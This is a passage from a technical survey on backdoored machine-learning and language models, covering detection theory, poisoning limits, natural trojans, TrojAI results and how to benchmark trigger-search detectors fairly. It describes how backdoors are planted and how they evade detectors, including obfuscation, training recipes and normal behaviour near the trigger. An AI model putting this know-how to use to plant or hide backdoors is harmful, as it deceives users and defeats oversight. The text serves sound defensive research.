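Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task for the defender, who receives one particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger x*.
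3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which.

The defender can read the whole function. The trigger is drawn at random because an attacker who knew it in advance could make f the unusual function and f* the normal one, and the defender could not tell them apart.

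For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender is almost certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1/d. To win, the defender labels a sample of random inputs with the function received, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspect input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs probably includes none that the attacker altered. The defender repeats the procedure many times and takes a majority vote.

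The proof gives a success rate of at least about 1 − 15dε. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the bound is about 98.5%. If d is a billion, the same guarantee would require a backdoor that affects only one input in a trillion.

This strategy can take exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Some classes allow an even faster defence. For a decision tree with uniformly random inputs, the defender can follow the suspect input through the tree and flag it if the path is unusually long, because a branch that very few inputs reach must be deep.

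Obfuscation removes the efficient defender's advantage. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored version contains a modified key that gives no information about the original answer at x*, and it returns the opposite answer there. After obfuscation, an efficient defender can do barely better than guess whether the program has the backdoor, even when shown x*. A defender who also had the original key would see the change at once, so information about how someone built a model can reveal a backdoor that an efficient defender can't detect from the finished model alone.

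Later work uses obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in language models, but the technique is still far too slow for practical use. In that work, even the models without backdoors must contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary language models do not contain.

### What ordinary poisoning can hide

These theorems rule out a detector that catches every backdoor. They do not show that poisoned data can produce an equally well-hidden one, because the attackers in them control the weights, the random numbers or the choice of function. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what poisoning can hide. If the attacker's secret rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, then training is a method of learning that rule from examples, and poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with the weights and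 as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's backdoored models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. Under a harder rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker's and defender's models both did no better than guessing on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

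The result concerns reconstruction, not detection, because the defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger. Without such examples, a search can still fail against a poisoned model that responds only to a complete random password, even if the backdoor uses no cryptography.

Trigger inversion can sometimes supply the missing examples. In another test, the backdoor required all its trigger strings to appear together, and Kaneko gave the trigger-inversion tool PICCOLO the target text and used it to suggest likely triggers. When the backdoor required one or two strings, the resulting examples were as useful as examples labelled with the true rule. When it required ten, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule accurately, even with 10,000 examples.

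### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences try to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the network on several randomly noised copies of each input and averaging the answers. This can neutralise a trigger that changes the input by less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either, because any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it behaves identically and gradient descent never changes it. A checker might find such a network suspicious, however.

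*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, in which the user gets correct answers without finding out which inputs are faulty. It gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo, say, 1,000, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, such as 900, and asks the program for 3 + 900, which is 903, and 4 − 900, which is 104. The user then asks it to add these two results, which gives 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers is very likely to be correct.

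The paper proves that related methods can remove backdoors from machine-learning models using only queries, provided the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear function or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to open-ended questions follow such a pattern. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved in practice, even for a trojan that the defender has already found.

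### Natural trojans

Some spurious triggers, like the wing shape that Neural Cleanse found, come from shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. These are called natural trojans, and an attacker could use them like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that may label any site with a soccer field as a school, because schools often have soccer fields and military bases rarely do. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it, without changing the model.

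The TrojAI evaluators first looked for clean models that several detectors had wrongly flagged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. These models had often received stronger adversarial training than the others. In one round of text classifiers, half of the wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. But many models with the same settings caused no false alarms, so these patterns do not establish the cause.

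The evaluators then optimised patches to fool road-sign classifiers. Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign itself most resembled the planted triggers. In backdoored models, these sometimes worked on more than 80% of images, often because the search had rediscovered a planted trigger. Excluding those cases, no small patch worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

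Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not seem to distort the programme's scores. However, the teams jointly misjudged only one of the 108 clean models in that round, so it provided little evidence on whether natural trojans are linked to false alarms.

A third experiment used a satellite-image classifier with 67% accuracy. Its error rate on military facilities differed greatly between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and pictures taken at other times. The evaluators had tried many time windows and reported the largest difference. They also assumed that the hour was unrelated to other features of the pictures, so the cause could be which facilities the satellites photographed at that hour. They have not yet tested whether detectors flag models with such weaknesses.

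*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports far more natural trojans. Its search, modelled on 20 kinds of planted backdoor, found 315 in 56 models downloaded from the internet, while existing scanners found at most 65. The paper argues that these are as dangerous as planted ones. TrojAI's patch results cover only one kind of trigger, so they do not contradict the higher count.

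There is much less evidence about natural trojans in large language models. TrojAI's study of the subject tested only planted trojans and left natural ones to future work. It found, for example, that a Gemma-2 model attended more to the word "thick" when that word was its planted trigger, but it used only five prompts per trigger. So far, the nearest equivalents to natural trojans in these models are the jailbreaks found by trigger searches.

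### When a natural trojan is a false alarm

Whether a detector is wrong to flag a natural trojan depends on the purpose of the check. When checking whether a supplier tampered with the model, the flag is a false positive, and acting on it could mean accusing an honest firm. But the same flag is a correct warning that the model is unsafe to use, because the soccer field hides the base however the classifier learned the shortcut.

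The remedy also depends on the cause. A developer can correct the soccer-field shortcut by adding pictures of bases with soccer fields to the training data. A planted backdoor gives the user reason to reject the model and investigate where it came from, since the same attacker may have planted others.

To find the cause, a checker can test the suspected trigger on other models trained on similar data. If it works on most of them, the data is the likely source, though someone may have poisoned a dataset they all share. A trigger that works almost every time on one model and hardly at all on the others is more likely to be deliberate. But an attacker could strengthen a shortcut that already exists in ordinary data, and the model's behaviour alone might then never reveal the tampering.

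## Testing a new search-based detector against the established methods

To show that a new search-based detector improves on established methods, a tester has to compare them on the same models, with the same access and amount of computation. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a test set for image classifiers, reports that differences in settings and hard-to-reproduce results have led to many unfair comparisons and false conclusions in published work. It therefore runs 12 attacks against 16 defences in one framework, for 11,492 evaluations.

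The same principle works on a smaller scale. Before running and scoring the detectors, the tester states what the new detector can access, chooses baselines with the same access, builds a set of test models, and fixes a budget.

### Access and baselines

Anyone testing a detector should state whether it has access to the weights, output probabilities, clean examples, a reference model, or any hint about the trigger or the target behaviour. Hints narrow the search. For example, a detector that searches only for triggers of at most five tokens at the end of the prompt has far fewer possibilities to cover than one that allows any wording in any position.

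A baseline also has to detect the same kind of thing as the new detector. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that even methods for the same kind of text classifier differ in what they flag. ONION flags individual words, while BBCaL flags whole inputs by checking how consistent the classifier's predictions are as the input changes. Neither determines whether the model itself has a backdoor.

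| What the detector has | Baselines with the same access |
|---|---|
| Any of the access below | Random search and a plain token sweep, at equal budget |
| Prompts and answers only | Feeding answers back as prompts; an investigator model such as Petri's; ICLScan, if the tester names a suspected behaviour |
| Control over the start of the answer | CodeScan, for a named security flaw; BAIT, if token probabilities are also available |
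| The weights | GCG and Microsoft's scanner for language models; CSO-LLM, PICCOLO and DBS for text classifiers; Neural Cleanse and K-Arm for image classifiers |
| The weights and the base model | Decoded weight differences; ADL; Diff Mining |
| Many models known to be clean or backdoored | MNTD; classifiers that use weight statistics |
| The training data | Activation clustering; spectral signatures |
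| A running agent and its logs | ReAgent; trace classifiers; replacing one component at a time |

Random search uses the same proposal method, judge and budget as the new detector, but ignores the scores when choosing what to try next. If the new detector does no better, using the scores isn't helping, however many backdoors it finds. When a language model proposes the inputs, random search asks it for varied situations without showing it any results. The AuditBench results with batches of varied inputs suggest that this can be hard to beat.

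The token sweep works as in ToxScreen. For an image classifier, a list of standard patches in standard positions can replace it.

### Building the test set

The test set needs three kinds of model: backdoored models, clean models fine-tuned from the same base on the same data without the poisoned examples, and controls trained to answer normally when the trigger is present. A detector that flags these controls is responding to unusual training data rather than to a backdoor. Two results in model diffing were at first mistaken for detections for this reason.

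Reese and colleagues report an experiment from the TrojAI programme that shows why such controls matter. Researchers trained probes to separate triggered text from clean text. Some probes scored well even on the input embeddings, before the model had processed anything, probably because they had just learned to recognise the trigger's last word. When the researchers ended the clean texts with that word too, probes on the input embeddings did no better than guessing, but probes on later layers still worked.

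The tester should also check that each backdoor works. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers a ready-made collection covering eight attacks, six model architectures and seven scenarios, and reports how often each target behaviour occurs with and without the trigger. Adding a one-word trigger raised a backdoored Llama-2-13B model's compliance with harmful requests from 9% to 91%. It raised a backdoored Mistral-7B model's compliance from 58% to 90%, but the original Mistral model, which had no backdoor, already complied with 84% of harmful requests. A harmful answer from the Mistral model is therefore almost no evidence of a backdoor.

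Some of the planted backdoors barely worked. A trigger based on the year 2024 was supposed to make a Llama-2-7B model write negative text, but the model did so only 5% of the time with the trigger and 2% without it. Such a model has little backdoor behavior to detect, so the tester should report weak backdoors separately. The published results also compare backdoored models with the originals, so a tester would need to train clean fine-tunes and trigger controls. Hughes and colleagues add that BackdoorLLM doesn't vary the trigger's position or the share of poisoned data.

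A test set can also make detection too easy. In TrojAI's first language-model round, each trigger and target was a fixed phrase. A model trained with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it saw "mercury", which revealed the backdoor. BAIT's perfect TrojAI score came from this round. The evaluators later trained models to answer the question properly and then advertise a fictional product, in different words each time. In the next detection round for language models, the submitted detectors had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. Reese and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the drop, but it shows that a perfect score on one kind of backdoor may not carry over to others.

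### Holding out whole families

If a detector is tuned and tested on models with the same kinds of backdoor, it may score well but fail on other kinds. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the detector BEAT failed on six models backdoored with EmbedX, an attack that hides the trigger in the embeddings of three tokens and changes a classifier's label. In its original paper, BEAT had an average ROC-AUC of 99.6% on backdoors that remove a model's refusals. The 2026 paper attributes the failure to a mismatch between BEAT's assumptions and the way EmbedX works. However, the trigger mechanism and the target behaviour both changed, so the test can't show which mattered more.

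Suppose a tester has three families of trigger (fixed strings, topics and dates) and three families of behaviour (a fixed text, harmful compliance and insecure code). They can tune every detector on the four combinations that pair strings or topics with fixed text or harmful compliance. They keep the other five, which involve a date, insecure code or both, for the final test.

The training recipe should vary too. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted the same backdoors in small text classifiers with three recipes:

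- The default recipe poisoned 3% of the data and stopped training once the trigger worked 70% of the time.
- The conservative recipe used the same stopping rule, but poisoned only 0.5% and halved the learning rate.
- The aggressive recipe poisoned 3%, used five times the default learning rate, and trained for 200 passes through the data.

One study tested PICCOLO, DBS and a classifier that uses weight statistics. The conservative and aggressive recipes each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate-speech dataset, the classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

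In the case that Yan and colleagues examined in detail, the recipes made trigger searches fail in different ways. After conservative training, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 for the default, so a search that reached the trigger would probably not have flagged it. After aggressive training, the loss hardly changed in a large area around the trigger, so it could not guide the search. Any search-based detector could fail in the same ways. The recipe comparison covers only backdoored models, so it does not show whether a lower threshold would have caught the missed backdoors without raising many false alarms.

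### Keeping the test models hidden

In most rounds, TrojAI divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. Teams could download the training set, but the evaluators kept the other two on their own computers. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which the evaluators ran without network access. This prevented people from inspecting the test models by hand.

Even a hidden test set can leak information through its scores. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and keep the changes that raised their scores. The holdout set was a check on this, because a detector tuned to the test set would do worse on the holdout set. Reese and colleagues found no sign of such tuning in the round they studied, the image classification round of February 2021.

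Some submissions overfit the training set. Three early submissions from the team that included Purdue scored very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets.

Some detectors were also too specialised to the round they were built for. One from the University of California, San Diego did well on the image round of December 2020 but poorly on the rounds before and after it. By contrast, some of the Purdue team's later detectors also worked on earlier rounds. A tester can check for this by tuning a detector on one collection, such as BackdoorLLM, and testing it unchanged on another.

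### Fixing the budget

The tester should set three limits for each method: queries to the suspect model, tokens processed by all models together, and GPU-hours (one graphics card running for one hour). Each method stops at the first limit it reaches. A single limit would not account for all the computation a search uses. An agent run may count as one query but use 40,000 tokens, and computing a gradient takes more work than generating one token. A detector may also use other language models to write its proposals and judge the answers.

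With 100,000 queries, a sweep can test 24,000 tokens on four prompts each. GCG tests 256 candidates on ten prompts at each step, so it can run only about 39 steps, far fewer than the 300 that ToxScreen allowed. The tester should record results at several points, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, because the best method may depend on the number of queries.

Some methods do most of their computation in advance, as MNTD does when it trains its shadow models, and the tester should report that computation separately. All methods should run on the same hardware, as they did in TrojAI. Search results depend on random starting points, so a fair comparison uses the average over several runs, not the best run.

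### Three separate scores

A detector can flag a backdoored model without finding the trigger, and it can elicit the target behaviour with a string unrelated to the trigger, as happened in the 2023 trojan detection contest. The tester should therefore record three results for each model:

- **Flagged:** the detector's score for the whole model is above a threshold fixed in advance.
- **Trigger recovered:** the detector reports the exact trigger or a working substitute. A substitute must produce the behaviour on new prompts much more often in the backdoored model than in its clean fine-tune.
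- **Behaviour elicited:** at least one input produces the target behaviour, and repeated trials show that it does so more often than ordinary inputs do.

Substitutes for the trigger count as recovery because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, part of a trigger is often enough to reveal a compromised model. Comparing the backdoored model with its clean fine-tune excludes most general jailbreaks, which would work on both models. For a topic trigger, the tester can write new prompts that fit the detector's description and check whether they set off the backdoor.

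### ROC-AUC and cross-entropy

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability that the model is backdoored, the loss is

−[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)].

If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored, the loss for that model is 2.3, and at 0.999 it rises to 6.9. In its early rounds, the programme set a target loss of 0.345, half the loss from guessing 50% for every model.

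This led teams to put a lot of effort into adjusting their probabilities. One team cut its loss from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. Another team got the lowest loss in its round, 0.147, with a detector that gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92. A different submission from the same team separated clean and backdoored models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 instead of 0.958, but its loss was higher, at 0.244. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure.

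Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can also find very different shares of backdoored models at a low false positive rate. Suppose detector A scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean model and the rest below every clean model. Detector B scores every backdoored model above 90% of the clean models but below the other 10%. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.90, but at a false positive rate of 1%, A finds 90% of the backdoored models and B finds none. The tester should therefore also report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, with a threshold chosen on models outside the final test.

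Cross-entropy is still useful if people will act on the probabilities themselves, for instance when deciding which models to inspect by hand.

### How many models the test needs

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its false positive rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^13, which falls to 5% when r is about 21%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 21% with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 clean models with no false alarms.

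Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models contain backdoors, and a detector finds 88% of them, about the rate for Microsoft's scanner on fixed outputs. It would correctly flag about 9 models and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about 9 of the 109 alarms would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show a rate that low, a tester would have to run the detector on about 3,400 clean models and get no false alarms. Recovering the trigger is an easier way to deal with false alarms, because the user can test each reported trigger on new prompts. If this ruled out 95% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, about 5 false alarms would remain alongside the 9 real ones.

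When two detectors run on the same models, the cases where they disagree are the most informative. Suppose the new detector finds 45 of 60 backdoored models and the baseline finds 39. If the new detector found eight that the baseline missed, and the baseline found two that the new detector missed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time between equally good detectors, so the lead of six models is weak evidence that the new detector is better.

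Disagreements between the new detector and existing ones also show whether the new one adds anything. In the February 2021 image round, the best single TrojAI submission had a cross-entropy loss of 0.322, while a combination of each team's best submission had a loss of 0.228. The evaluators needed models with known labels to learn how to combine the submissions.

Sample size depends on the number of models, not the number of verdicts. In one TrojAI round on reinforcement learning, only 29% of the 17 verdicts on backdoors with a particular trigger pattern were correct. The round had 816 verdicts on 48 models, or 17 per model, so all 17 apparently concerned the same model. Most detectors misjudged that model, but this is weak evidence of how hard the trigger pattern is to detect in general.

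### Sensitivity to settings and weak backdoors

TrojAI's evaluators also studied which properties of a model make detectors fail. The choice among well-known architectures and datasets often made no difference. The number of training passes, the batch size and the learning rate had a larger effect, which fits the results from Yan and colleagues. Detection accuracy tended to be lower on models with few classes.

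A detector's own settings can matter as much. The evaluators varied the settings of a strong weight-analysis detector for object detection models one at a time, retrained it, and ran it on 119 models. Changing the learning rate reversed some verdicts, and the values that reversed them overlapped heavily with those that didn't, so there was no clearly safe range. A tester should therefore vary the new detector's main settings and report the spread of results.

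Detectors had mixed results on backdoors that work only some of the time. In a question-answering round, the evaluators replaced the backdoored test models with ones whose triggers worked much less well, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. In the first language-model round, they took the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, and tried them on 12 models whose triggers had failed to reach the usual 95% success rate. Results varied widely, and in the worst case the score fell to about 0.5. Twelve models are too few for firm conclusions. Such models still belong in the test, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a low success rate.

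### Extra steps for agents

The tester should run the detector on the agent's language model alone, using the harness's prompt format and tool descriptions, and then on the whole agent. The test set should include agents with a backdoored model, agents with a clean model and a poisoned memory, and agents with a clean model and an altered tool. A scan of the model should flag only those with a backdoored model. A scan of the whole agent should flag all three kinds and, ideally, identify the compromised part.

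Some backdoors should respond to triggers in the user's prompt, some to triggers in memory, and some to triggers in tool results. A memory test needs at least two tasks, one in which the agent saves an entry containing the trigger and another in which it retrieves that entry. As controls, clean agents should encounter the same triggers.

The tester also has to confirm that each attack works on each agent. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the BadChain attack succeeded on 97% of web tasks when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on none when it used GPT-4o mini.

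The tester has to run each agent several times because the same agent can act differently each time. Suppose a triggered agent misbehaves in 60% of runs and a clean agent makes a similar-looking mistake in 2%. A single run would miss 40% of the backdoored agents. With five runs, flagging an agent after at least one bad run would catch 99% of the backdoored agents but also wrongly flag about 10% of the clean ones. Requiring at least two bad runs would catch 91% and wrongly flag only 0.4%. These figures assume the runs are independent, so the tester has to reset the memory and files between them.

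Scores should cover the whole trajectory, because an agent can upload a user's credentials and then give a normal answer. Feng and colleagues' framework records the context, plan, retrieved memory and tool result at every step. It measures task success and attack success separately and gives every model the same tasks and step limit. It also logs how the software builds prompts and retrieves memories, so that someone else can repeat a failed run. If a detector is meant to prevent harm, the tester should also record whether it raised the alarm before the harmful action.

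### How a comparison can mislead

Adding the planted trigger to the list of candidates, as ToxScreen did for its token sweep, makes a search look much better than it is. In a fair test, one person plants the backdoors and another, who doesn't know the triggers, prepares the search. If the detector uses a language model to write proposals, the tester should also check that the model's instructions contain no examples resembling the planted triggers.

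Running baselines at default settings gives the new detector another unfair advantage. Careful tuning greatly improved GCG's results in the 2023 contest. Each baseline should get as many tuning runs as the new detector, on the same tuning models. Each should also reproduce a result from its own paper first, because a failure suggests a mistake in the set-up.

If the judge's instructions name the suspected behaviour, they can account for much of the detector's success. For example, a judge told to look for advertisements will find a hidden advertising backdoor that a general judge might miss. The comparison is fair only if the tester has declared the suspected behaviour as part of the detector's access and given the same information to every baseline. The tester should also use one judge to guide the search and a different one to score the final results, since a long search may find outputs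 that the first judge wrongly scores as showing the target behaviour.

Finally, a detector may do well only because nobody has tried to evade it. The tester can check this by giving someone a copy of the detector and a fixed training budget, and asking them to plant a backdoor that it misses. Against a search-based detector, an obvious approach is to train the model to behave normally on inputs that almost match the trigger.

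Making a backdoor harder to detect can also weaken it. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match their base model closely on clean inputs. Backdoors meant to switch off refusals then worked on only about 9% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% after ordinary training. The tester should therefore report each evasive model's attack success rate and ordinary accuracy, along with whether the detector caught it.
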